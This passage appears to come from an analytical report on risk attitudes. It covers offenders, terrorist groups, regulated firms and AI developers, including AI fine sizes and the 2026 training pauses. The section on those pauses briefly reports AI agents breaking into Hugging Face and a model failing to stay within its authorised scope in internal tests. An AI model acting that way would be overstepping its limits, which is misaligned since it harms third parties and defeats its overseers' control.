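Failed attempts can produce the same pattern, but only if whatever makes punishment more likely also makes attempts fail more often. Suppose a risk-neutral burglar succeeds 80% of the time and gains 10, and has a 30% chance of a penalty of 20 whether or not the burglary succeeds. Raising the chance to 33% or the penalty to 22 lowers the burglar's average payoff by 0.6. If extra police patrols raise the chance to 33% and also interrupt more burglaries, cutting the success rate to 75%, the average payoff falls by 1.1. The burglar then responds more to certainty than to severity, and so would a slightly risk-averse one.

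Impatience also affects how offenders respond to punishment, because a prisoner has to wait to enjoy hidden loot. Suppose a thief values money a year from now at 80% of money today. Loot worth 10 today is worth 3.3 to the thief after a five-year wait and 1.1 after a ten-year wait. Doubling a five-year sentence therefore raises the loss from 6.7 to 8.9, while doubling the chance of prison doubles the expected loss. Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals’ Implied Risk Preferences*, show that offenders who discount future gains can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, even if they are risk-averse and find each further year in prison at least as bad as the last.

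Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, add stigma and judgment-proofness to the list. A harsher penalty may add little to the stigma of a conviction, and a higher fine doesn't affect someone who already can't pay a lower one.

These rebuttals don't show that offenders are risk-averse. Mungan and Klick accept that existing evidence can't distinguish their explanation from a taste for risk, but they suggest testing for two differences that a simple taste for risk doesn't predict. If forfeiture matters, extra police should reduce thefts of goods that take time to sell more than thefts of cash. Extra patrol officers, who catch thieves early, should also have a larger effect than extra detectives.

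For an AI developer, the closest thing to forfeiture is an order to withdraw a product. A developer caught making an unlawful release would lose the future revenue from it as well as paying the fine, which gives the developer more reason to fear detection. A regulator therefore could not conclude that developers were risk-seeking just because they responded strongly to inspections.

### Estimates for terrorist groups

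Researchers have tried to measure attackers' risk aversion more directly, mostly by studying terrorist groups. The researchers use portfolio theory, in which an investor chooses a mix of assets by weighing the average return against how much returns vary. For a terrorist group, the assets are methods of attack and the return is usually the number of people killed or injured. A risk-averse group would accept fewer casualties on average in exchange for a more predictable result.

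Phillips (2010), in *The Preferred Risk habitat of AL-QA`Ida Terrorists*, studied 95 al-Qaeda attacks between August 1998 and November 2007. He took the group's choices of attack method from the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database. He estimated each method's risk from the research organisation RAND's records of the deaths caused by all groups over the same period.

| Method | Share of al-Qaeda's attacks | Average deaths per attack, all groups | Standard deviation of deaths |
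|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 72.6% | 4.95 | 2.00 |
| Armed assault | 14.7% | 1.93 | 1.71 |
| Assassination | 4.2% | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| Unconventional | 4.2% | 16.83 | 49.92 |
| Hostage-taking | 2.1% | 11.72 | 22.97 |
| Arson | 1.1% | 0.37 | 0.94 |

Al-Qaeda mostly used bombs and guns, which have similar and fairly low standard deviations. To test whether this concentration was greater than chance would produce, Phillips randomly reassigned the shares in the table, plus a further 1% for attacks of unknown type, among the methods. Across ten random assignments, the spread of risk levels averaged twice al-Qaeda's, and a second set of ten gave a similar result.

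Twenty random combinations are a small benchmark, and they vary widely around their averages. One had a slightly smaller spread than al-Qaeda's, and another happened to match al-Qaeda's mix. About 87% of al-Qaeda's spread comes from the "unconventional" category, which contains only the four attacks of 11 September 2001, so the comparison depends heavily on how often a random combination gives that category a large share.

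The risk figures may also describe al-Qaeda poorly. The method gives bombing a standard deviation of 2 deaths, but the yearly average for al-Qaeda's own bombings ranged from 4.25 deaths per attack in 2006 to 117.5 in 1998.

Phillips also tested whether al-Qaeda replaced old methods with equally risky new ones, and found that it didn't. It turned from bombing to the attacks of September 2001 and then back to bombing, with some kidnapping and assassination. He concluded that the evidence was only "somewhat consistent" with a preferred level of risk, and interpreted departures from that level as calculated. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because he treats both constant and changing levels of risk as signs of calculation.

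A preference for bombs also does not establish risk aversion. Unconventional attacks killed more people on average, so a risk-neutral group that wanted to maximise deaths per attack would have chosen them. But groups have limited money and people. If one unconventional attack used the same resources as four bombings, the four bombings together would kill 19.8 people on average and the unconventional attack 16.8, so a risk-neutral group would also choose bombs.

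Phillips (2013), in *The end of Al-qa´ida*, calculates a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.56 for al-Qaeda. This is between 0, the coefficient of a risk-neutral agent, and 1, the coefficient of an agent with logarithmic utility (ln w). A group with a coefficient of 0.56 and no existing influence would be indifferent between about 21 units of influence for certain and an even chance of 100 units or nothing. Phillips argues that groups with logarithmic utility survive longest because they maximise the growth of their share of deaths and political influence, and that al-Qaeda's coefficient was too low to achieve this.

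The coefficient describes how al-Qaeda values deaths and influence, so it doesn't predict how a thief would feel about losing money or going to prison. It also depends on the assumption that the group has a stable utility function of the right kind. *Prospect Theory and Terrorist Choice* (Phillips and Pohl, 2014) instead applies prospect theory to RAND data on deaths and injuries. Under that theory, a group can seek risk when it expects losses. Researchers can therefore infer different attitudes to risk from the same kind of attack record, depending on the model they choose.

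Other evidence suggests that terrorists think about risk, but it does not show whether they seek it. CREST's *Terrorist decision making* draws on more than 80 terrorist autobiographies and finds that the terrorists considered security and risk continuously and rationally, as a risk-seeking attacker also would. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller (2015) conclude from behavioural research that terrorists have bounded rationality, meaning they reason with limited information and ability. Some of their choices may therefore be errors, as in the experiments with attackers.

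Qian and colleagues overstate this literature when they use it to justify their model of risk-averse attackers. They cite Phillips's 2010 article as concluding that al-Qaeda is risk-averse and always shows the same degree of risk aversion, but the article doesn't estimate a degree of risk aversion, and its second test found large changes in risk. Qian and colleagues are more careful about whose attitude the research describes. They attribute risk aversion to the groups and their planners, because of limited resources, and not to the individuals who carry out attacks. Risk aversion that comes from limited resources is an effective attitude, and it could change if a wealthy sponsor replaced the group's losses.

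A criminal gang that wants to steal an AI model may face similar limits, though an intelligence agency may not. Neither has al-Qaeda's goals, so a security team can't simply adopt 0.56 for its attackers.

### What firms' compliance reveals

Firms seem to obey environmental rules more than the penalties justify, which is the opposite of the puzzle in street crime. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, noted that American regulators rarely inspected most polluters and seldom fined the violators they found, yet firms apparently complied much of the time. Harrington showed that risk-neutral firms may behave this way if the regulator treats past violators more strictly, so a modeller need not attribute the compliance to risk aversion.

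When a regulator treats past violators more strictly, an observer who compares only a firm's expected fine with its cost of complying can mistake a risk-neutral firm for a risk-averse one. Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 a year. Each year, the regulator inspects a tenth of the firms in good standing and moves violators to a watch list without fining them. It inspects half of the firms on the list, fines violators 15 and returns compliant firms to good standing. A firm on the list faces an expected fine of 7.5, which is less than the cost of complying. But complying gives it an even chance of returning to good standing, where it can violate and save 10 a year for ten years on average before it is next caught. A risk-neutral firm therefore complies while it is on the list and violates otherwise, which costs it about 1.7 a year on average, compared with 7.5 if it stays on the list and keeps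 violating.

Firms also learn from what happens to others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*. An additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, and it affected other mills almost as strongly as the fined mill. The other mills probably concluded that the regulator was more willing to impose fines than they had thought. Risk-neutral mills would do the same, so the size of the response doesn't reveal their attitude to risk.

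Tax records allow a comparison between firms with different owners. *Are Family Firms More Tax Aggressive than Non-Family Firms?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2010) found that large American companies run by founding families avoided less tax than others. Greater caution could explain this if families with most of their wealth in one company are more risk-averse than diversified shareholders. The researchers favour a different explanation, which is that outside shareholders may suspect that complicated tax schemes help the family take money from the company, and the share price would then fall. A risk-neutral family would also want to avoid that fall.

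Export controls show how different a fine is from losing access to a market or a supplier. In 2017, the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion for illegally sending American technology to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE after finding that the company had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow.

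ZTE took a gamble that nearly destroyed it, but it may not have liked risk. Its managers may have thought that the department wouldn't check, or would only impose another fine. They may also have been protecting themselves and their colleagues at the company's expense.

### How large AI fines are relative to developers' wealth

In the records so far, attitude to risk is difficult to separate from beliefs and incentives, but a modeller may not need to separate them for fines on large AI developers. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American state laws set much lower limits. California's frontier AI law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3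 million for later ones.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion faces a 20% chance of a $2 billion fine, which is 3% of a turnover of about $67 billion. The expected penalty is $400 million. If the developer's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, the Arrow-Pratt approximation gives a risk premium of

½ × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × ($2 billion)² / $500 billion ≈ $1.3 million

Risk aversion adds about 0.3% to the expected penalty. A coefficient of 20 would add only about 3%. If a modeller misjudges the chance of a fine by one percentage point, the estimated expected penalty is off by $20 million, about 15 times the risk premium. For a possible fine of $1 million under a state law, the premium is about 32 cents.

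Risk aversion would add 10% to the expected penalty only if the fine reached about $57 billion, more than a tenth of the developer's value. Under the 3% limit, only a developer with a turnover of at least $1.9 trillion could face such a fine.

Practical costs may matter more than the risk premium. If the developer had to raise the $2 billion quickly and this cost it an extra 5%, the expected extra cost would be $20 million. A developer that avoided the gamble because of that cost would show only effective risk aversion.

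The calculation changes if the developer could lose half its value, perhaps because a regulator withdraws its main product or an accident drives customers away.

| Gamble for a developer worth $500 billion | Expected loss | Risk premium (coefficient of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of losing $2 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.0013 billion |
| 1% chance of losing $250 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
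| 20% chance of losing $250 billion | $50 billion | $33 billion |

A risk-averse developer would pay about twice the expected loss to avoid a 1% chance of losing half its value, and a modeller who assumed risk neutrality would miss half of the deterrent effect. (The bottom two rows use the exact utility function, because the approximation fails for such large losses.)

Attitude to risk also matters for small developers, since the EU can fine them up to €15 million even if 3% of their turnover is far less. For a developer worth €50 million with the same coefficient, a 20% chance of the full fine has an expected cost of €3 million and a risk premium of about €0.9 million. The Commission may well impose less, but the firm has to consider the possibility of the full amount.

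These figures treat the developer's market value as its wealth, which suits diversified owners better than managers who could lose their jobs.

### The pauses of 2026

Several AI developers gave up speed for safety in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described a pause of several weeks in Anthropic's riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

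Risk-neutral developers would also pause if they came to believe that an accident was more likely, so the pauses don't show that these companies are risk-averse. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can gain $1 billion by releasing a model now. The table shows the highest chance of an accident at which it would release the model, for two sizes of loss.

| Loss from an accident | Risk-averse (coefficient of 2) | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking (coefficient of −2) |
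|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 9.8% | 10% | 10.2% |
| $250 billion | 0.20% | 0.40% | 0.68% |

With a possible loss of $10 billion, all three developers release the model if they put the chance of an accident at 5%, and all three hold it back if an incident raises their estimate to 15%. An observer who sees them pause can infer that their estimates changed, but learns almost nothing about their attitudes to risk. With a possible loss of $250 billion, the thresholds above which the developers hold the model back differ by a factor of more than three. But to infer a developer's attitude to risk from its decision, an observer would have to know whether it put the chance of an accident at 0.3% or 0.5%, and the developer itself probably couldn't say.

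The 2026 pauses followed incidents that gave companies reason to change their estimates. OpenAI's August announcement came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and tests of GPT-6.1 Astra revealed a specific fault in that model. A risk-neutral company also has reason to wait if it can use the time to add safeguards or learn more.

Other incentives changed during the same months. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers in August, and American authorities were investigating AI companies. A voluntary pause may have looked cheaper than one imposed by a regulator, or useful for keeping customers. A company also loses less by pausing if its rivals slow down too, and some rivals were publicly discussing doing so. The people in charge may simply not have wanted to hurt anyone, which is a different motive from risk aversion.

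OpenAI's other decisions don't clearly show its attitude to risk either. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), the company restarted its largest planned training run of this kind on 28 August. Less than a week later, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI might seem risk-averse judging only by the pauses, or risk-seeking judging only by that release, but a risk-neutral company could have made all of these decisions if it believed that its new safeguards were good enough for one model but not for the other.

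Better evidence would come from a gamble whose odds and payoffs outsiders could estimate. For example, a developer that paid much more than the expected loss to insure against a well-understood risk would at least show effective risk aversion. To find out whether that came from its owners' preferences, its managers' fears or the cost of raising money after a loss, a researcher would have to compare developers that differed in those respects.
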